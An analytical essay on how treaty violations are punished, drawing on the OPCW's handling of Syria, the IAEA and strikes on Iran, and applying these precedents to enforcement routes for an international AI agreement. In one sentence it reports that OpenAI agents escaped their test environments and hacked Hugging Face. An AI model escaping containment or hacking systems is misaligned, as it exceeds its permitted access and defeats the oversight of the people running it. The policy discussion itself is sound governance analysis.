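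The penalty came more than four years after the attacks. In July 2020 the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council gave Syria ninety days to declare the weapons it had used at Ltamenah and the places where it had made them. Syria did not comply, and the following April the Conference took away its right to vote, to stand for the Executive Council and to hold office, with 34 members abstaining. Syria remained a party and kept all its obligations, which was sensible, because expelling it would have released it from the ban.

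There is little evidence that these measures changed Syria's behaviour. Its declaration was still incomplete when Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, with 19 of 26 issues unresolved. Large chemical attacks stopped after Douma, before the Conference gave the OPCW its new powers. The United States, Britain and France had bombed Syrian chemical facilities a week after Douma, and the government was winning the war by other means. Either could explain the change better than the Conference's vote. The new Syrian government let OPCW teams into the country in 2025.

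Through these decisions, the OPCW, which has 193 members, did what Russia's vetoes were meant to prevent. It continued to investigate, named the Syrian air force as responsible and punished Syria. Other governments and prosecutors can use the evidence. The OPCW could act because Syria had joined the convention and a two-thirds vote was enough. Its findings have more standing than the MSMT's because Russia and China are members of the OPCW.

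### Penalties that need no Council vote

A treaty body can usually take something away from a state only if the state gets it through the treaty. Individual governments have more to withhold. The main options differ in who decides on them and in whether they can be used against a state that never joined:

| Penalty | Who decides | Can it reach a state outside the treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of rights | The treaty's members or governing body | No |
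| Loss of technical help | The body that provides it | Only if the state receives such help |
| Export controls | Each supplier, often under common rules | Yes |
| National sanctions | Each government | Yes |
| Countermeasures | A state injured by the breach | Only if the outsider has broken some other obligation to that state |

Suspension is the easiest penalty to arrange and probably the least painful. In principle, the OPCW can suspend a permanent member of the Security Council, since its rules make no exception for one. Members can also achieve part of the effect through ordinary elections, as they did in November 2023, when Russia failed to win enough votes to keep its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council.

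Technical help matters more to states that depend on it. In March 2007 the IAEA's Board cut or restricted 22 of its 55 projects in Iran, after the Council told the Agency to limit such aid. Iran continued to enrich uranium. A treaty body could make this penalty heavier by giving members something valuable to lose. But much of the IAEA's help goes to medicine and farming, and cutting it can hurt people who had no part in the breach.

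Export controls can also reach states outside a treaty. India had not joined the NPT when it tested a nuclear device in 1974, and the countries that sold nuclear technology responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 its members have required most buyers to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear activities, whether or not they belong to the NPT. The Chemical Weapons Convention includes a similar rule in the treaty itself, which since 2000 has barred its parties from trading a class of listed chemicals with states that have not joined. This ban gives those states a reason to join and makes it harder for members to escape the rules by leaving.

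These controls depend on suppliers, which have other interests. The group works by consensus, so Russia or China can block a change to its common rules, although neither can stop another member from adopting stricter rules of its own. In 2008 the United States, which wanted India as a partner, persuaded the group to exempt the country. Suppliers outside the group can also sell what its members refuse to sell.

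National sanctions reach furthest when the country imposing them controls something others need. On the day of the Iran veto, the American government sanctioned two companies and three people it accused of helping Iran move money through digital currencies. The United States can also threaten foreign banks with the loss of access to dollars, even if their own governments consider the trade lawful. In 2018 the EU forbade European companies to comply with the sanctions the United States had restored on Iran. Many large companies left Iran anyway, because the American market was worth more to them.

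Sanctions of this kind can also target a permanent member. In January 2019 the EU used a new sanctions regime for chemical weapons against Syrian scientists and Russian military intelligence officers. The officers were suspects in the nerve agent attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England. More than twenty governments had already expelled Russian diplomats over that attack. But the freedom to act without the Council also lets a powerful state punish others without any finding by an inspectorate. The United States did this to Iran after leaving the nuclear deal in 2018, when the IAEA was still reporting that Iran kept to the deal's limits.

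Many penalties need no special legal justification. A state is generally free to refuse a loan, cancel a visit or expel diplomats. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. If the penalty would break an obligation to the offender, for example under a trade agreement or an aviation treaty, the state has to show that it is taking a lawful countermeasure or find an exception in the agreement. World trade rules have an exception for measures taken under the UN Charter, which covers sanctions ordered by the Council but not those a government imposes alone. That government has to rely on a separate exception for its essential security interests.

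The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules on countermeasures in its articles on state responsibility of 2001, which are not a treaty but which courts often follow. An injured state may suspend an obligation it owes to the offender, on several conditions:

1. The offender must actually have broken an obligation, and a state that acts on a mistaken belief bears the consequences.
2. The injured state must first call on the offender to comply, and must normally give notice and offer to negotiate.
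3. The measure must aim to bring about compliance, be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, be reversible.
4. It may not involve force or violate basic human rights.
5. It must end once the offender complies.

A formal finding by a treaty body helps with the first condition. The finding does not bind a court, but a government that acts on it is much less exposed than one that relies on its own intelligence.

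Under the Commission's articles, a breach injures every other party to a treaty if it radically changes the position of them all. New Zealand could therefore count as "injured" by a secret laboratory in Iran. The Commission's commentary gives disarmament treaties as an example, because each party disarms on the understanding that the rest will too. Parties may dispute whether a given breach of safeguards is grave enough. If it is not, other parties may still demand that the offender stop, but the Commission left open whether they may take countermeasures. A treaty could settle this by stating which breaches entitle every party to respond, and what responses it allows.

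None of this works against a state that never joined the treaty, because that state has not broken it. Such a state is also not normally responsible for helping a party break the treaty. Under the Commission's articles, a state that assists a wrongful act is responsible only if the act would also have been wrongful had that state done it itself. A neighbour outside the treaty that sells pumps to a violator therefore does not breach the treaty, and only the Council can order it to stop.

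### The strikes on Iran

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed the sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on 22 June. The fighting lasted twelve days. Israel and the United States began a second campaign on 28 February 2026, which led to a temporary ceasefire in early April, according to *Iran Accuses US and Allies of Politicizing UN Security Council* in Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Hezbollah, Iran's Lebanese ally. The Council authorised neither campaign, but this was not because of a veto, since neither country had asked it to authorise force.

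The Charter forbids states to use force against one another unless the Council authorises it or they are acting in self-defence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs" until the Council has taken the necessary measures. Israel relied on this right, saying that Iran was close to being able to build nuclear weapons and had repeatedly called for Israel's destruction, and that the two states were already in an armed conflict. The United States told the Council in June 2025 that it had acted in collective self-defence with Israel, to destroy Iran's enrichment capacity and remove the threat of an Iranian bomb. When the second campaign began, President Donald Trump again spoke of eliminating imminent threats, and he included Iran's missiles and navy among the targets.

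Most of the legal criticism concerns imminence. Many governments accept that a state need not wait to be attacked before defending itself, but the traditional test, from an exchange between Britain and the United States in the 1840s, requires a need that is "instant, overwhelming" and leaves no time for deliberation. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. Grossi said during the June fighting that his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make one. American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet on 15 June.

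Israel's defenders answer that the traditional test does not suit nuclear weapons. Once a hostile state has a bomb it may be too late to stop it, so the question should be whether this is the last good opportunity to act. This argument is strong for a small country, but the attacker decides for itself when the last opportunity has come, on evidence nobody else can check, and any state that fears a rival's research could make the same argument. The claim that Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict does not depend on imminence. They had fired missiles at each other in April and October 2024, and Iran armed groups that were fighting Israel. Critics reply that the 2024 exchanges had ended months earlier, and that a long hostile relationship does not entitle either side to resume fighting whenever it chooses.

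Israel set a precedent in June 1981 when it bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq and claimed self-defence. The Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter but imposed no sanctions on Israel. A resolution condemning the strikes of 2025 or 2026 would have needed the consent of one of the states that carried them out.

The IAEA's finding gave the attackers no additional right to use force, because a breach of a safeguards agreement is not an armed attack and countermeasures cannot include force.

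The United States has since used force to enforce the arms embargo as well. On 7 November 2026 the American military command for the Middle East set up a task force called Iron Gate to stop weapons reaching Iran across its land borders and the Caspian Sea, alongside a naval blockade, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Трамп: "Железные врата" уже блокируют поставки оружия в Иран*. Trump claimed that almost nothing was getting in or out. If that is true, the blockade has done more to stop the trade than any panel of experts could. But Article 42 of the Charter lists blockades among the military measures that the Council may take, and the Council has not authorised this one. The Caspian route also leads to Russia, so stopping a shipment there could mean a confrontation with another nuclear power.

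The attacks badly damaged the enrichment plants but left the IAEA knowing much less about what remained. After the first campaign, inspectors made about a dozen visits to undamaged sites before the end of November 2025. Since the second campaign began, they have worked only at the Bushehr power plant. They have also been unable to inspect a fourth declared enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections* reports that the United States, Britain, France and Germany told the Board this on 19 November 2026.

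The four governments argued that letting a state choose when to meet its safeguards obligations would deal the system a devastating blow. Iran's mission in Vienna asked in reply whether bombing safeguarded facilities, and threatening to bomb them again, was supposed to strengthen the system, according to Yeni Şafak's *Nükleer denetim çağrısı gerilimi tırmandırdı*. The strikes do not excuse Iran's older breaches, but other states that admit inspectors can fairly ask the same question, because a list of declared sites also helps anyone planning an attack. A government that expects a finding of noncompliance to lead to bombing has a strong reason to keep its next plant off the list.

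## Choosing an enforcement route for an AI agreement

Iran, Syria and North Korea needed a permanent member's protection to escape new Council sanctions, but the United States and China could veto sanctions against themselves. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* calls them "the two dominant players in AI development". An AI agreement that left them out would miss much of the most advanced work, but if they joined, either could block any Council penalty for breaking it.

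No such agreement exists yet, but researchers and campaigners have drafted several, and their drafts differ on who would punish a violation.

### What the proposals say about enforcement

The most detailed text is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. The drafters say they are not well versed in international law and offer the text as an illustration.

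The draft bans AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. It requires states to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before they start. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s must be in a facility that the state has declared to inspectors.

A new International Superintelligence Agency would enforce these limits. Its Executive Council would have the same composition as the Security Council, with five seats for the Security Council's permanent members and ten for elected states. No member would have a veto, because each would have one vote and a majority would decide. A majority could order an inspection of a suspected site, and the host state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours. If the Executive Council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware, call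 for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

Under the draft treaty, Protective Actions include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes. Any party may take them against any state, including one outside the treaty, if it has "credible evidence" of prohibited work. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. Except in emergencies, a party must first try other approaches, such as trade or financial sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. A party may therefore use force without going to the Security Council, and a veto there would not prevent an attack.

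The draft bases Protective Actions on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and its parties promise not to treat them as aggression. That promise may not settle whether the actions are legal, because the Charter takes priority over other treaties and a state outside the treaty has made no such promise. An attack on that state's data centre would raise the same dispute as the strikes on Iran over whether the threat was imminent. The evidence would probably be weaker, since a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is training a prohibited model or answering customers' questions.

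*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a different approach, a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would leave enforcement to its parties and give the Security Council no role. Developers of models above a computing threshold would have to satisfy AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. If the institutes judged a model's risks unacceptable, the parties, which would need to include the United States and China, would have to ensure that the developer paused work on it.

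A state could still judge its own case under an agreement that leaves out the Council. The review notes that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models developed in its own country. An American institute would then assess American models, and the American government would decide whether to make the company stop. This could protect a violator as effectively as a veto. Under the proposal, an international institution might do the inspections, but it could not force a pause.

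Several other proposals would create an agency like the IAEA. According to Scholefield and colleagues' review, the campaign group PauseAI wants an international AI safety agency, Tolga Bilge an international commission, and Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil a UN treaty with its own monitoring and enforcement body. The review does not mention a route to the Security Council in any of them, which leaves open what would happen after the agency found a violation. If drafters copied the IAEA Statute, the case would go to the Council by default.

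Robert Trager and colleagues propose enforcing an AI agreement through trade. An international organisation would certify that a state met its standards, and certified states would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. A state that lost certification would therefore face a penalty without a Security Council vote. This could work well against a small exporter, but less well against the United States, whose products other states may not want to give up.

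These proposals also set very different thresholds, from 10²¹ FLOP (Miotti and Wasil) to 10²⁵ (PauseAI). Under a low limit, violators would include universities and small companies in many countries, most of whose governments have no veto. Nearly every case under a high limit would involve the United States or China, which could both veto enforcement.

### The Council's dealings with AI

Britain convened the Security Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023. The United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). In December 2025, four Council members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement on AI and international security. The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, notes that the statement took no position on AI governance, and attributes its careful wording to disagreement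 among UN members about whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

On 23 September 2026 France, then the Council's president, held a Council meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the first specifically on that subject. In July a large group of OpenAI agents had escaped their test environments and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. France argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's responsibilities. A future referral would need a similar argument, because exceeding a computing limit is not obviously a threat to the peace.

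At the meeting, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and fast systems for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with systems for evaluation and verification. In Xinhua's account, neither proposed that the Council punish violations.

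The permanent members were divided. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that Britain said protecting the public could not be left to technology companies, and that France wanted an international framework to regulate AI. The American representative, Michael Kratsios, told the Council, "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. China called for stronger regulation and cross-border cooperation. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. China risks little by taking that position if the framework leads to a body where it has a veto.

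Two days after the meeting, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI, which President Trump prefers to call "super intelligence". In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promised an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also said that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from their talks included this.

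These commitments set no limit on AI development that an inspector could check. They could still help later, because an incident channel would give the two governments practice in telling each other about failures.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned of an "uncontrolled race" over AI at a Security Council debate on 24 November (Yeni Şafak's *UN chief warns AI is transforming warfare, urges action on autonomous weapons*). At a summit in Barbados, he asked UN members to set up a framework for managing AI risks by next year, with independent oversight (The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). He will have to persuade the United States, which objects to the idea itself.

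### The case for the Council

The Council's main advantage is its authority over states that never join the agreement. This matters more for AI than for nuclear material, because a developer can rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. If a violator moved its training run to a data centre in a state outside the agreement, the parties could ask that state to stop the run, but only the Council could order it to.

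A Council decision would also give governments a legal basis for blocking chip sales that a trade agreement protected. If a violation were so dangerous that governments wanted to use force, the Council could authorise them to do so, and they would not have to argue that they were acting in self-defence.

The other argument is that powerful states won't accept enforcement they can't block. The Soviet Union refused to give up its veto over sanctions in 1946. American officials now reject any global regulator for AI, and they seem unlikely to let fifteen states order the United States to surrender chips. They might accept an inspectorate if the United States could veto the penalties that followed. On this view, a treaty with a weak enforcement clause is better than a stronger one that neither the United States nor China signs.

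There is some evidence against this. All five permanent members joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which members can vote to suspend a state's rights and no state has a veto. Russia stayed in after losing several votes there. But suspension does little harm to a great power, so joining the convention shows that permanent members will accept majority findings and mild penalties, not that they would accept the loss of their most valuable computers.

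### The case against it

If the Security Council enforced the agreement, a permanent member accused of breaking it could veto any penalty. The penalties would then apply to about 190 countries but not to the five with vetoes, two of which do the most advanced AI work. Other governments might reasonably ask why they should admit inspectors on those terms.

The veto would also cover many places outside the United States and China. Companies from both countries build data centres abroad, and a host government might expect protection if inspectors found a violation at one of them. Russia and China were protecting partners in the nuclear cases, but in an AI case a permanent member might also be protecting its own company's equipment and models.

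Speed may be the most serious difficulty. A state usually needs years to build an enrichment plant, and the plant is still there to inspect when the Council discusses it. A training run can finish in weeks. The draft treaty counts one H100 as 990 trillion operations a second. At an assumed 40% of that speed, 10,000 of these chips would perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. They would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days and reach 10²⁵ in 29 days. The largest cluster that a state could keep undeclared, with 16 chips, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴.

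The Council took 48 days just to meet about Iran after the referral of September 2026. A month-long training run would have finished in that time, and its developer could have copied the trained model and stored it anywhere. Sanctions could not undo that run, though they might deter another.

The Security Council can act quickly when no permanent member objects. It imposed sanctions on North Korea five days after the nuclear test of October 2006. Delay in other cases mostly reflects disagreement, which a deadline in the treaty would not remove.

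### A hypothetical violation

In a hypothetical case, a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors find an undeclared site with 10,000 H100-class chips on the tenth day of a 10²⁵ FLOP run, which will finish on day 29. The treaty has its own council of fifteen states, including the five permanent members of the Security Council, which decides by majority without a veto.

To keep the comparison simple, both councils divide in the same way. Twelve members want to penalise the violator and two abstain. The remaining member is a permanent one. It votes no if it is the violator or the violator's protector, and otherwise votes with the twelve. Votes in the table are in the order for, against and abstaining:

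| Violator | Ordinary referral to the Security Council | Snapback: draft to keep penalties suspended | Restraint pledge, if the permanent member keeps it | Treaty's own council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent member | 12–1–2: vetoed | 1–12–2: penalties start | 12–0–3: passes | 12–1–2: passes |
| Permanent member's ally | 12–1–2: vetoed | 1–12–2: penalties start | 12–0–3: passes | 12–1–2: passes |
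| State without a protector | 13–0–2: passes | 0–13–2: penalties start | 13–0–2: passes | 13–0–2: passes |
| Non-party without a protector | 13–0–2: passes | 0–13–2: penalties start, if the clause covers non-parties | 13–0–2: passes | 13–0–2: passes, but binds only parties |

The routes also differ in speed. The draft superintelligence treaty gives an accused state five days to explain itself and one day to admit inspectors. If the treaty's council needs two more days to vote, it can make a finding on day 18. The other dates below start from that finding and use the pace of earlier cases:

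| Route | Possible date of first penalties | Slower precedent | Available penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary referral | Day 23, as with North Korea in 2006 | Day 340, as with Iran in 2006 | Any trade, financial or diplomatic sanction; force |
| Snapback | Day 48, under a thirty-day clause | None if a finding triggers it; the Europeans waited years before using theirs | Only penalties the Council has already approved |
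| Restraint pledge | Day 23 | Day 340 | Only the measures that the pledge covers |
| Treaty's own council | Day 18 | More than four years, as with Syria's chemical attacks | Order to stop, closer monitoring, loss of chips and voting rights |

Only the treaty's council and a very fast Security Council would act before the run ended. A snapback clause could set a period shorter than thirty days, but the Security Council's members would then have less time to negotiate a way out.

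If the violator is a permanent member, an ordinary referral fails because that member can veto it. A non-binding pledge not to use the veto would work only if a government that had hidden 10,000 chips from inspectors then kept its promise. Snapback avoids the veto in theory, but China and the United States would each have to approve it in advance, and both have a good reason to refuse. If any party could trigger it, as in the Iran deal, Washington, for example, could give notice against China and then veto the draft that would keep the penalties suspended, imposing sanctions even if the other fourteen members opposed them. Requiring a finding by the treaty's council first would remove this danger, but a permanent member would still be reluctant to authorise sanctions on itself.

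That leaves the treaty's own council, which can find the violation and order the state to stop but can't make a permanent member obey. The other parties could withhold chips, but the United States already restricts sales of high-end chips to China, allowing some under licence, according to VOA. A chip cutoff would threaten China more if the agreement had first given it better access. The other parties have less to withhold from the United States. China's most obvious response to an American violation would be to ignore the limit too. The prospect of that response may deter cheating in an ordinary arms race, but if the limit exists because training beyond it is dangerous whoever does it, China's retaliation would add to the danger.

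A finding would still be useful. Without one, each government would have to judge its rival's conduct from its own intelligence, and might start a secret run because it wrongly suspected its rival of one. The offending government might also prefer to stop the run before a public vote. If a company had acted without the government's knowledge, the government could shut down the site, report the breach and admit inspectors, and the treaty's council could close the case without sanctions.

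The vote against a permanent member would probably be closer than twelve to one. Suppose American or Chinese pressure persuades five of the twelve to abstain, leaving seven votes for the finding, one against and seven abstentions. The finding would fall two votes short in the Security Council even without the veto. The result in the treaty's council is unclear, because the draft superintelligence treaty requires "a majority" for findings without specifying which kind. The finding would pass if only votes for and against count, as in the IAEA's Board, but fail if the treaty requires a majority of all members, which would be eight.

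The treaty's council has more leverage over a permanent member's ally. If the ally depends on imported chips, every party that carried out the council's decision would stop supplying it. Its protector might keep supplying it, as Russia and China did with oil for North Korea. But the protector would then also be breaking the treaty, and if it imported its own chips, it could lose access to them too. An ally of China that used Chinese-made chips would be much less vulnerable to a cutoff.

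Enforcement is easiest against a state that no veto protects. On day 18 the treaty's council can order it to stop, and the Security Council can then impose sanctions that every country must apply. All four routes produce a penalty in this case, so a drafter has little reason besides speed to prefer one over another. An enforcement clause that worked only against such states would have some value, but it would miss the states with the most computing power.

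The Security Council is the route to use against the non-party, which has broken no promise and which inspectors have no right to visit. Inspectors would have to rely on satellite images, purchase records and informants, so day 18 would probably be unrealistic. The treaty's parties can refuse to sell the state chips, which is already the presumption in the draft superintelligence treaty, but it would still have its existing 10,000. The Security Council can order the state to stop the run and order its neighbours to stop helping. If a permanent member protects the non-party, the ordinary vote becomes 12–1–2 and the resolution fails. The treaty's parties would then have only their own trade and financial measures.

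### Treaty penalties first, then the Council

The example suggests using the treaty's own penalties first and keeping the Council for tasks only it can perform. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can similarly impose penalties themselves and bring especially grave cases to the General Assembly and the Security Council.

An AI treaty's council would vote within a week of receiving the inspectors' report. A finding of noncompliance would trigger an order to stop the run and a freeze on chip deliveries, with no second vote. If the state had not complied after two more weeks, the parties could apply trade and financial penalties from a list in the treaty. Scholefield and colleagues cite research which found that treaties were more effective when they concerned trade or finance and had enforcement mechanisms. This supports putting such penalties in the text.

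The case would go to the Security Council if the violator was outside the treaty, or if the parties wanted to use force or make sanctions binding on every country. A veto would block these additional measures, but the treaty's own penalties would continue.

Drafters could also ask the Council for one resolution at the start, while the permanent members still want the agreement, ordering all states, including non-parties, to keep AI chips out of undeclared sites. The Council set a precedent in resolution 1540 of 2004, when it ordered every state to take measures to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. Some governments complained then that fifteen states were making law for everyone else, and they would probably complain again. But the basic prohibition would already bind non-parties, so a later veto could block only additional penalties.

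The design depends on several drafting choices:

| Question | Suggested rule | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| How does the treaty's council make a finding? | Majority of votes cast; the accused state may speak but not vote | Pressure on small states to abstain; a violator judging itself |
| Who chooses the inspectors? | The agency, from a list that states review before any dispute | A state rejecting every inspector |
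| When must the council vote? | Within seven days of the inspectors' report | Iran's case, where the Board took 454 days to report its finding |
| How do the first penalties end? | Inspectors certify compliance, or two thirds of the council vote to end them | A need for repeated votes to keep penalties in force |
| Who may respond to a breach? | Every party, for breaches that the treaty lists | Disputes about who counts as injured |
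| When does a case go to the Security Council? | Automatically after thirty days without compliance, with a list of requested measures; at once for a non-party | Referrals that request nothing |
| What happens if a state withdraws? | Twelve months' notice, with inspections continuing and an open case remaining open | A violator leaving to avoid a penalty |

The rule on inspectors corrects a weakness in the draft superintelligence treaty, which requires both the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection to approve the team. The draft requires the agency to maintain lists of approved inspectors but has no provision for a state that approves too few. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can object to inspectors when it receives the list of names, but not after it has been told of an inspection.

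The twelve months' notice comes from the draft superintelligence treaty, which also requires a departing state to give up its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. This safeguard would be effective if a state complied, but a government leaving to train a larger model is unlikely to surrender its chips first.

The combined design has other weaknesses, most obviously that the United States may refuse to join a treaty whose council can penalise it by majority vote. Drafters could limit the first penalties to a halt, monitoring and a freeze on deliveries, and leave out the power to confiscate chips. They could also let a state shield military secrets from inspectors. Each concession would make membership more acceptable but cheating easier. China might prefer to send every case to the Security Council, so the two governments would have to agree on the enforcement route as well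 as the limits.

Automatic penalties would also make the treaty's council and its inspectors more cautious, as ElBaradei was over Iran. Council members might be reluctant to make a finding that would stop a project worth billions of dollars. Graded penalties would help. An error in a declaration would lead to more monitoring, and only a hidden training run above the limit would lead to a freeze.

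None of these rules helps much if inspectors find the training run after it has finished. The treaty's council could order the state to delete the model, but inspectors could not be sure that nobody had kept a copy. The council could instead limit the computing power for running the model, which would be easier to check than deletion if the state had no other hidden chips. Early detection therefore matters more for an AI agreement than for the nuclear system, and better chip monitoring might help more than heavier sanctions.

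The combined design also has no lawful way to use force against a violator protected by a veto. MIRI's draft fills that gap by letting each party attack on its own judgement. Few people would want to wait for the Security Council if a training run really threatened to kill everyone, but governments disagree about how likely that is, and MeriTalk reports that Trump has publicly dismissed such warnings. A clause allowing force might therefore keep out the states the agreement most needs. If they did join, the clause would allow one nuclear power to bomb another's data centre based on what it believed the computers inside were doing. The combined design accepts the opposite risk, that a permanent member finishes a dangerous run while the other parties can only apply economic and diplomatic pressure.
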